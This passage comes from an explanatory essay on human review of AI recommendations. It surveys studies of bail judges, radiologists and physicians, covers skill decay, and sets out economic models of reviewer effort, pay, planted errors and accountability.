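They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, although this figure has a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Of the people they released, 15.9% later committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that releasing everybody would have led to a rate of 14.7%, which implies that the people the judges detained were, on average, safer than the people they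 released.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges overrode it about as often as the weaker ones did, and for defendants with similar scores. Experience did not predict skill either, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Fear of blame may explain some of this, since *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges were more likely to follow advice to detain just before a contested election.

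All of the judges received the same kind of report, so having extra facts was not enough. The better judges seem to have known which facts mattered. Talking to defendants might have given the others more useful information or only more to misread. The judges rarely talked to defendants, so the study can't show which.

The Allegheny workers and the bail judges were also trying to correct different kinds of error. The workers could check a score built on faulty data against the correct data. The judges were trying to improve on a forecast, and nobody can be certain whether a particular person will miss a court date. That difference probably explains part of the contrast between the two studies, though the workplaces differed in many other ways. It suggests that a deployer can expect more from a reviewer who checks the software's facts than from one who re-estimates the risk.

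In an experiment with 227 radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues measured the value of AI advice separately from the value of information the AI lacked. The radiologists all saw chest X-rays, and in some cases they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined view of five experienced specialists.

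The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' view. The AI's predictions brought no such gain, although on their own they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The specialists had also seen the clinical history, so part of its benefit may come from both groups having the same information. Still, the radiologists' unaided readings contained information that the AI had missed. A statistical formula that combined those readings with the AI's predictions had an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

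The radiologists could not combine the AI's advice with their own judgment as well as the formula did. The advice helped them when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and made them worse when it was unsure. It also helped when the radiologist was unsure, and hurt when she was confident that the patient was healthy. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because that would only make the gain smaller.

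The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds of disease by four. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at about 31%. If the AI reports the same shadow, she learns nothing from it. But if she treats the report as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, she gets 64% and may treat a healthy patient.

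Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Under a rule requiring review of every recommendation, the radiologist usually does see the prediction.

### Where the AI does better alone

The radiology result fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most research used language models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

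The outcome depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse. Two tasks from one of the experiments, with an equally accurate AI in each, show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
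| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find, read and code 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments differed in other ways too, so dividing the work may not be the cause.

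Medical experiments compare an AI more directly with the people reviewing its answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

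The AI alone would have done better still. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, based on the study's counts. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where it was right, so their review left 128 errors instead of 92. The AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. GPT-5 alone scored 92.7% on a larger set of similar questions, which would leave reviewers even fewer errors to correct. These were exam questions that included all the relevant facts, so the physicians had no private information to contribute.

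Trials with written patient cases have also failed to show that review adds anything. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed better with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view, but neither arrangement reliably beat the AI alone. Unaided physicians can do much worse than AI. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a clinical AI system named the right leading diagnosis more often than each of eight primary-care physicians, by 7 to 47 percentage points, though each physician saw only about 30 cases.

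On exam-style medical questions and in predicting misconduct on bail, algorithms alone now do better than decisions reviewed by a person. For diagnosis from a written case, a physician's review has not been shown to improve on a strong model's answer. There are exceptions in other kinds of work. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. But they solved problems jointly with the model, which gives a person more opportunity to contribute than approving or rejecting a finished recommendation does.

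A more capable AI may not improve reviewed decisions. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that workers who overrate an AI can cut their own effort so much that a more capable AI worsens the joint result. A more capable AI improves the result when workers judge its ability correctly.

Accuracy on a written case also leaves out much of what a clinician does. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary-care physicians raised their adherence to medical guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0% by reviewing an AI's recommendations, and made very few harmful changes. One rejected advice to start a patient on a thyroid drug without first confirming the need with a test. The paper also cites earlier work in which language models tended to recommend more tests and referrals than treating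 physicians, at a higher cost, and clinicians' plans were more practical. If a patient can't take time off work for three appointments, the AI can plan around that only if somebody tells it.

People are also needed to notice when the software is working from bad data, as in Allegheny County, and to answer for the decision. None of these jobs necessarily requires a person to approve every recommendation. A hospital could let the AI make the diagnosis while staff check the data it uses and talk to patients about what they can manage. Where the AI is more accurate alone, this would keep much of what people contribute while giving them fewer chances to replace right answers with wrong ones.

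### When explanations help

Many deployers show the reviewer an explanation along with the recommendation, hoping that flaws in the explanation will help the reviewer spot a wrong answer. But a language model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, so the explanation may just make the reviewer more likely to agree.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a 2024 competition for health projects and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Both groups with AI made better decisions than those who worked alone. Seeing the reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, but their decisions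 were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendation. They were swayed by how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent the reasons seemed across the judging criteria.

Lane and colleagues also warn that the AI's reasons may have led evaluators to reject promising but unconventional projects. But a competition has no set of right answers. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, four experts provided the benchmark, so an "error" here means a disagreement with them. Press coverage of a newer version of the study is more negative. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations with explanations may lead to worse decisions than those without.

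An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), which tracked evaluators' mouse movements, suggests that explanations can also help. When the AI said an entry failed an objective criterion, evaluators who examined its advice more closely overrode it more often, especially if they could see its reasons. The reasons may have given them something to test, but evaluators who already had doubts may also have looked more closely.

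Citations should be easier to check than an argument, because the reviewer can read the source. In Chanda's experiment, physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one in 77% of cases where they saw support for it, and in 34% where they saw none.

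Physicians were also misled when they thought the sources supported a wrong answer from the AI. When they had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases where they thought the sources did not support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought the sources did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign source quality at random, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. Still, a physician can read a source carefully and be misled, because it may be accurate but not apply to her patient.

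Reviewers may need to learn how often convincing explanations turn out to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had any condition in which participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both, the pair did better by 0.30, although the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the experiments could explain these results.

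If explanations are useful only with feedback, many reviewers are unlikely to benefit much from them. The clinician who confirms a wrong refusal of knee surgery may learn of the mistake only if the patient appeals and somebody passes on the result. A bail judge never learns that a person she detained would have come to court. A deployer could provide some of this feedback by telling reviewers about successful appeals or giving them cases whose answers it already knows.

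Explanations can also draw reviewers away from the original file. The Allegheny tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros. They add that the workers might instead have trusted the list, stopped opening the records, and so missed more.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer's skill can fade if she stops using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at several centres who had begun using AI to help find adenomas. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% before they had worked with it and 22.4% afterwards.

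The drop is large, but the study was observational, so something other than skill could have changed between the two periods. Other researchers have disputed that the AI caused the drop, and the journal has published a correction. Bauer treats the result as one piece of evidence among several, which seems right. The result is reason enough to test whether reviewers are losing skill, but not enough to estimate how fast.

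Bauer's own contribution is a model of how much practice a reviewer needs. People build skill by working through cases themselves and lose it when they only approve the AI's output. The model assumes that they learn only from cases in which the AI fails. Let *h* be the share of cases that the reviewer works through, *p* the AI error rate, *φ* the speed at which she learns from failures and *γ* the speed at which unused skill fades. She gains skill in proportion to *φph* and loses it in proportion to *γ*(1 − *h*). Her skill holds steady when the two are equal, which gives

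*h* = *γ* / (*φp* + *γ*)

As *p* falls, *h* rises towards 1, so the better the AI becomes, the more cases the reviewer has to work through herself to stay able to catch its mistakes. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox. With his settings for radiology, which include an AI failure rate of 10%, the radiologist must work through 92% of cases herself. Cutting the failure rate to 1% while keeping his other settings would raise that to about 99%.

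These percentages come from assumed learning rates, and the paradox depends on the assumption that reviewers learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer can learn from a case that the AI gets right, particularly if she was wrong herself. If she learned equally from every case she worked through, *p* would drop out of the formula and a better AI would not increase the practice she needs. The paradox fits better when a reviewer sees the AI's answer first and has to think for herself only if something looks wrong.

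Even then, new staff may find review harder than experienced staff do. The Allegheny workers knew how to interpret the county's records because they had spent years making decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, but their data end in 2017 and can't answer that. A deployer could have new reviewers decide some cases without the AI and compare their answers with later outcomes, but this takes time the software was meant to save. If Bauer's figure for radiology were right, a hospital that wanted to preserve its radiologists' skill could let them rely on the AI for at most 8% of their cases.

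## Why careful review may not be worth the reviewer's effort

A reviewer who has the skill and information to correct a recommendation still has to decide whether to make the effort. Reading a whole file takes time and concentration, while accepting the recommendation takes one click. Economists have modeled a perfectly rational reviewer who has no automation bias and never loses focus. Even she often accepts wrong recommendations, because checking takes more effort than it is worth to her.

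### When the better judge defers

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) model a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the case herself. She gains a reward *γ* if the final decision is right and suffers a penalty *β* if wrong. Solving the case takes effort *λ*, whether or not her answer is right. She knows the chance that the AI is right, *P*<sub>AI</sub>, and the chance that she would be right on her own, *P*<sub>H</sub>.

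If she accepts, she can expect *P*<sub>AI</sub>*γ* − (1 − *P*<sub>AI</sub>)*β*. If she solves the case, she can expect *P*<sub>H</sub>*γ* − (1 − *P*<sub>H</sub>)*β* − *λ*. She accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

If reviewing took no effort, the reviewer would accept only when the AI was at least as accurate as she was. Because it does take effort, she will also accept when the AI is somewhat less accurate. Suppose the clinician who reviews knee requests would be right 85% of the time and the software is right 80% of the time. The effort of working through a file lowers her payoff by 0.5, and a right decision is worth *γ* + *β* = 5 more to her than a wrong one. She then accepts if the software's accuracy is at least 0.85 − 0.5/5 = 0.75. It is 0.80, so she accepts, although she is the better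 judge. Working through the file would make a right decision 5 percentage points more likely, which is worth 0.25 to her, less than the 0.5 she would lose in effort.

More training on the AI's weaknesses wouldn't help this clinician, because she already knows exactly how accurate it is. Real reviewers know less than she does. Qi and Wang cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it outperforms them, partly because they don't experiment enough.

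The rewards and penalties in the formula are the reviewer's own. If 5 were all that anyone had at stake, she would be right to accept without checking, because the check would take more effort than it was worth. But the patient usually has more at stake than the clinician. If a right decision is worth 100 to the patient, the check is worth 5 to him, while the clinician's effort is still only 0.5. She will check only if his stake affects her own enough, through her concern for him or through what her employer rewards and punishes.

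In this example, the deployer could get her to solve the case by raising her own stakes above 10 or by cutting the effort required by more than half. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for right answers that the reviewer works out herself. A bonus of *λ*/*P*<sub>H</sub>, here about 0.59, exactly offsets her effort in expectation and puts the bar back at 0.85. To pay it, the deployer has to know that the answer was right and that she did not copy it. The researchers could observe both in their experiment with 180 people, but this is rarely possible in a workplace.

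### Why a better AI costs more to check

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, a US business school, studied employers who can't see how carefully a reviewer checks and so pay her for results. If the AI is rarely wrong, careful checking rarely changes the result, so pay for results gives her little reason to check. As the AI becomes more reliable, the pay needed to keep a person vigilant rises, which Bastani and Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, a rational company might respond by delaying its use of AI, dropping the human check and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps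 people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and corrects an AI error with probability *q*(*e*). She never changes a correct recommendation, so the final error rate is *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). This is the formula from the first section with no harmful overrides.

A simple case shows how the paradox works. Let *q*(*e*) = *e*, so that effort of 0.5 catches half of the errors, and let effort cost the reviewer *e*²/2, so that each extra bit of care is harder than the last. The deployer pays her *R* for each decision that turns out right. Each decision is right with probability 1 − *p* + *pe*, so her expected gain is

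*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate *Rp* and her costs at the rate *e*. She stops where the two are equal, at *e* = *Rp*. To hold her effort at 0.5, the deployer must set *R* at 0.5/*p*:

| AI error rate (*p*) | Reward per right decision (*R*) | Expected pay per case | Expected pay per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 9,950 |
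| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 999,500 |

Each time the AI's error rate falls tenfold, the reviewer's pay has to rise about tenfold, and each corrected error costs about a hundred times as much. Nearly all of her pay is for work the AI did. When the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, she would earn 49.50 per case by accepting everything, and her effort adds only 0.25. Better screens or tools that make checking easier would lower the pay required, but even if checking took half the effort, the pay would still have to rise tenfold with each tenfold drop in the error rate.

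Yin and colleagues prove that this pattern does not depend on the particular numbers. Whenever pay rises in a straight line with accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They then allow any payment rule based on which decisions were right, including random spot checks, bonuses for reaching an accuracy target and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. The required pay still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but their minimum for it rises only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Reducing *p* from 10% to 0.1% triples that minimum, whereas it multiplies the pay needed under a straight-line rule by about a hundred.

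The second result is limited, because its proof requires a single payment rule to work at every AI error rate. A deployer who knows the error rate can pay much less. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and the deployer pays nothing for single decisions but gives a bonus of about 82 for each batch of 100 cases with no errors left in it. The reviewer's best choice is again an effort of 0.5. She earns the bonus about 61% of the time, so she costs about 0.50 per case instead of 49.75. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, a bonus of about 824 for each perfect batch of 1,000 keeps the cost at 0.50. But this scheme is risky for the reviewer, who misses the bonus in about four batches out of ten even when she works exactly as hard as the deployer wants. And if she learns of an early mistake, she has no reason to check the rest of the batch.

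Fines are another way to avoid the theorems' conclusions, because the theorems assume that pay never falls below zero. At an AI error rate of 0.1%, a fine of 500 for each missed error would also produce an effort of 0.5, and the reviewer would expect to lose 0.25 per case in fines. But 500 is 4,000 times what that effort costs her on one case. Few employees could pay such a fine or would take a job that carried one. So a deployer can avoid the steep rise in pay by making the reviewer bear large losses for rare mistakes, some of which even a careful person will make.

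All of these schemes need someone to find out which decisions were right, and often no one does. If a clinician confirms a wrong refusal and the patient neither resubmits nor appeals, the records look the same as if the refusal had been correct. If only one missed error in ten is ever discovered, the reviewer risks her reward a tenth as often, and the deployer must pay ten times as much for the same effort, or 500 per decision when the AI is wrong in 1% of cases. Appeals also reveal mostly wrong refusals, because patients rarely complain about wrong approvals. A clinician whose pay depended on appeals would therefore earn the most by approving everything.

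### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose rewarding reviewers for finding errors the deployer has planted. The deployer attaches a recommendation it knows to be wrong to a randomly chosen share *ρ* of cases, and pays the reviewer a bonus *b* each time she corrects one. She knows *ρ* and *b* but not which cases contain planted errors.

She can expect a bonus of *ρbe* per case, and her effort cost is *e*²/2 as before, so she chooses *e* = *ρb*, which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. If 5% of cases are planted and the bonus is 10, her effort is 0.5 and she earns 0.25 per case on average, whether the AI is wrong in 10% of the other cases or 0.1%. Because she can't tell planted errors from real ones, she catches half of the real ones too. The deployer doesn't need to know the truth about ordinary cases, and it no longer pays her for the AI's successes.

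With planted errors, the bonuses needed to keep a reviewer attentive stay the same as the AI improves, but the cost per corrected error rises. The bonuses come to about 5 for each real error corrected when the AI is wrong in 10% of ordinary cases, 53 when it is wrong in 1%, and 526 when it is wrong in 0.1%. At some point the remaining errors are too few to justify the expense, unless each does a great deal of harm. The reviewer's time adds to the cost, since one case in twenty is planted and produces no real decision.

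Planting errors may also help with the attention problems described earlier, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. If the AI is wrong in 1% of ordinary cases, planting errors in 5% of all cases raises the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer sees to about 6%.

The model assumes that reviewers never change a correct recommendation, which hides a weakness in the scheme. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, such as approving or refusing surgery, a reviewer who overrides every recommendation corrects every planted error and collects every bonus without opening a file. Even a few wrong overrides can do damage. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and she corrects half of its errors, her review does more harm than good once she wrongly changes more than about 0.5% of the correct recommendations. The deployer therefore also needs cases where the recommendation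 is known to be correct, and must penalise her for changing those recommendations.

Airports already use a form of planted error. Because weapons are so rare in luggage, many airports project stored X-ray images of them onto the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines this practice, which many countries require. The January 2020 version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) forbids any hint that a projected image is coming. After the screener reacts to the image or misses it, a message reveals it. Each screener logs in under a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. The screener also gets a message if she raises an alarm when nothing has been projected, so the system records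 her responses to ordinary bags as well.

Airports use the images to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much. Their experience shows that a workplace can use planted errors every day, but it doesn't test the bonus that Yin and colleagues propose. It also shows that convincing planted errors are hard to make. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, some projected weapons look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible placement, which could make the system less effective.

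A deployer can create planted errors by altering a good recommendation or by reusing a past case in which the AI was wrong. Altered recommendations are easy to produce in large numbers, but reviewers may learn to recognise them. Real past mistakes look natural, but the deployer needs a stock of them, which grows more slowly as the AI improves. The scheme can still work if reviewers recognise some planted cases. If a reviewer thinks an ordinary case is only 80% as likely to be planted as it was designed to seem, her effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. It falls to zero only if she can identify every planted case before she starts work. Yin and colleagues add that spotting a planted error usually requires the same check as spotting a real one.

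A planted error must also be indisputably wrong without being obvious. Such errors are easier to create with a gun in a suitcase than with a request for knee treatment on which two specialists might disagree. If the deployer's answer is debatable, reviewers learn to earn the bonus by guessing what the deployer thinks.

A planted error is harder to undo in a benefits office or an insurance company than at an airport, where the false gun is only an image. If the deployer plants a wrong refusal in a live request and the clinician confirms it, someone has to stop the letter before it reaches the patient. In WISeR, that person would normally have three days, and the patient might lose part of that time. Closed files are safer because those patients already have a decision, but the deployer must disguise the dates and remove any trace of the outcome.

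The evidence that the scheme works comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues tested it on labelling tasks based on survey and protein data, with simulated workers who chose their effort as the model predicts. For the same statistical precision, it cost roughly 70% to 80% less than the alternatives. It still did better when the simulated workers responded to the bonus only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as planned. The simulated workers couldn't resent being tested or tell each other which cases were fake, so the result shows that the arithmetic is sound but doesn't show how a hospital's staff would react.

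### What professional duty adds

These models assume that the reviewer cares only about pay and effort. Many real reviewers also want to protect the person whose case they are deciding, and would check a file even without a reward. *Knowledge at Wharton* warns that professional norms alone will not keep reviewers attentive when the AI rarely fails. Whether this is right depends on what reviewers feel a duty to do.

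Suppose the reviewer values each error she corrects at *v*, because she has spared someone harm. Her effort without any bonus is then *vp*, which shrinks as the AI improves, just as it does with pay. A clinician who checks files to help patients has less reason to check when only one file in a thousand contains a mistake. But if she believes that signing a refusal without reading the file is wrong in itself, her reason to read it is as strong when the error rate is 0.1% as when it is 10%. Rules of professional conduct that require the check itself could therefore sustain effort better than appeals to the good it does, although neither makes a dull task less tiring.

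Working with AI may weaken this kind of motivation. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Wu and others in which collaboration with AI often improved people's performance but could also reduce their interest in the work. They also cite evidence that the effect of pay on effort depends on how interested workers already are. So a deployer can't assume that a bonus simply adds to the care a conscientious reviewer would take anyway.

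### Choosing a less reliable AI

If a reliable AI makes people careless, a deployer might prefer one that fails more often. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, work out when this would be rational. In their model, an employee and an AI both look for the best option. The AI finds it with probability *a*, and the employee's chance of finding it depends on her effort. A better AI makes her own search less likely to affect the outcome, so she searches less.

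In one of their examples, the AI's choice stands whenever it finds the best option, and the employee puts in effort of 1 − *a*. Suppose that the option she would pick is worth 80% as much to the organisation as the best one. The organisation can then expect the following share of the best possible value:

*a* + 0.8(1 − *a*)²

Without an AI, the employee makes a full effort and the organisation gets 80%. With an AI that finds the best option 40% of the time, the organisation gets about 69%, because the employee cuts her effort by 40%. The AI improves the organisation's result only if it finds the best option more than 75% of the time.

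The loss is this large because the employee in the example reduces her effort point for point as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues show that a better AI always helps if her effort responds weakly enough, or if her goals differ enough from the organisation's. In their basic model, the AI either finds the best option or finds nothing, which is less dangerous than giving wrong answers. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reaches a similar conclusion with his own model, which he tested on 181 recruiters.

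The pay example shows the same effect and its limits. Suppose the deployer keeps the reward at 5 per right decision while the AI improves. When the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the reviewer makes a full effort and catches every error. When it is wrong in 10%, she catches half the errors, and 5% of the final decisions are wrong. When it is wrong in 1%, she catches one error in twenty, and 0.95% of the final decisions are wrong. In this example, a moderate improvement in the AI makes the final decisions less accurate, but a large one restores most of the lost accuracy even though she has nearly stopped checking. The perfect result at 20% depends on the unrealistic assumption that full effort finds every error.

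Effort also depends on who has the final say. Athey and colleagues show that the employee works harder when she makes the final decision, because she knows that what she finds will count. This is a reason for rules that give a person the last word, and it doesn't depend on people deciding better. But the advantage disappears if she is as happy with the AI's choice as with her own, which may be true of a salaried reviewer with no stake in the case.

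The model allows for an AI that gets people to pay attention by annoying them, which Athey and colleagues call "antagonistic AI". In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey gives the example of a hiring manager who prefers candidates like himself. An unbiased AI would recommend people he doesn't want, so he would read every application closely to find arguments against its choices. He would work harder but be no less biased. If the company let the AI overrule him instead, he would lose interest in the applications.

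Choosing a worse AI to keep reviewers alert also puts the people whose cases it handles at greater risk. A hospital would have to expose its patients to more wrong recommendations and trust its staff to catch enough of them. Planted errors seem a better way to keep reviewers alert, at least where the deployer can withdraw them safely, because they raise the number of mistakes the reviewer sees without adding to the AI's real ones.

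Another possibility is to use an AI whose failures are easier to predict. *Knowledge at Wharton* reports Bastani and Cachon's advice that companies should prefer an AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others. To see how much this could save in the pay example, suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, but all of its errors fall within a known tenth of the caseload, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The deployer can have people review only that tenth, at 4.75 per case reviewed. Averaged over the whole caseload, this costs about 0.48 per case, compared with 49.75 if the errors could be anywhere, and the reviewers still catch half of the errors. No real AI confines its errors so neatly, and a rule that requires a person to check every case would prevent the deployer from concentrating its reviewers where the errors occur.

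A weaker AI can also help for reasons unrelated to effort. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, told Wharton Human AI Research that a slightly less accurate AI could improve a team's results if it used information that the person lacked. The radiologist would then be less likely to count the same evidence twice.

Reviewers' effort depends as much on what they believe about the AI as on its real quality. Reviewers who overrate it cut back too far, as the last section described. Those who underrate it work harder than they need to, but Qi and Wang show that correcting this mistake can lower a company's profit, because the extra care partly makes up for workers' tendency to put less effort into each task than the company would like. Such a company would have a financial reason to leave its staff mistaken about the AI.

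### When disagreeing has its own price

The models so far concern the effort of finding out whether a recommendation is wrong. A reviewer who already suspects an error may still hesitate to override the AI, because a mistake made against its advice would look worse than one made by following it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a reviewer who suffers an extra loss when she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The loss might come from an audit or a public outcry. It might also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and a recommendation can set the point from which they measure a loss.

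Suppose a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial considers it four times as bad to release someone who then commits a crime as to jail someone who would have behaved. She should release anyone whose risk is 20% or less, because at 20% the expected harm of the two choices is equal. Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail, and she would face extra blame if she released the defendant against this advice and he committed a crime. If a needless jailing counts as 1, the extra blame counts as 5, which raises the total for a bad release from 4 to 9. She now releases only people whose risk is 10% or less, and jails defendants whose risk she puts at between 10% and 20%, whom she would have released without the extra blame.

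The judge can still estimate the risk accurately. She may have spent an hour on the file and learned something the algorithm didn't know, but her decision no longer reflects it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the larger the extra loss, the more often reviewers follow recommendations and the worse their decisions become on average. If the loss is large enough, they depart from a recommendation only when they are certain. Decisions suffer most in difficult cases, where even a good decision has a high chance of turning out badly, and in some situations any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. A bonus for effort would not fix this, because it would pay her to study the case without reducing the extra loss from disagreeing.

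McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if judges are afraid to defy a recommendation to jail, the algorithm should recommend jail less often and make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The judge then loses some information, but she can act on her own view without a recommendation that others could later hold against her. The idea fits the chest X-ray experiment, in which the AI's advice did the most harm when its predictions were uncertain. A deployer could also audit a sample of accepted recommendations along with the overrides, so that agreeing with the software is no longer the safe choice.

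The model assumes that reviewers use their own information well. If they don't, penalizing disagreement may help. Most of the bail judges described in the last section did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Making judges more reluctant to override it might have improved most of their decisions, but it would also have discouraged the few whose overrides were better.

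## Experiments on paying reviewers and holding them accountable

If reviewers accept wrong recommendations because checking isn't worth the effort to them, they should check more when they have more to gain or lose. Researchers have tested this with bonuses, fines and accountability, mostly on online workers who earned a few pounds or dollars. These incentives often changed how people worked but improved the final decisions less reliably. Some people found ways to collect a bonus without doing the work.

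### Paying for independent answers

Holstein and colleagues tested their proposed bonus on 180 US residents from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence level, and could either accept the answer or go to a second screen to choose a category themselves. The researchers picked ten photographs on which people did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which they did about equally well.

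One group earned 6 pence for every right answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence for a right answer and a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen the category themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence for a right answer, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only to photographs on which the AI had low confidence. Each person could earn at most £1.80 under any of the schemes.

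| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer themselves, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were stronger | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI was stronger | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

The flat bonus nearly stopped people from clicking "accept", but their answers were slightly less accurate. Some went to the second screen only to enter the answer they had just seen. One participant admitted doing this for the bonus even when the AI was right. The 45.4% figure overstates this copying, because someone who works honestly on an easy photograph will often reach the same answer as the AI.

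The targeted bonus directed people's effort better. People accepted 45% of the AI's answers when no bonus was on offer and 10% when one was. Their accuracy rose by about seven points on the photographs where people were stronger than the AI. They finished an average of 23.6 photographs, compared with 25.4 in the group without a bonus, and found the task more mentally demanding.

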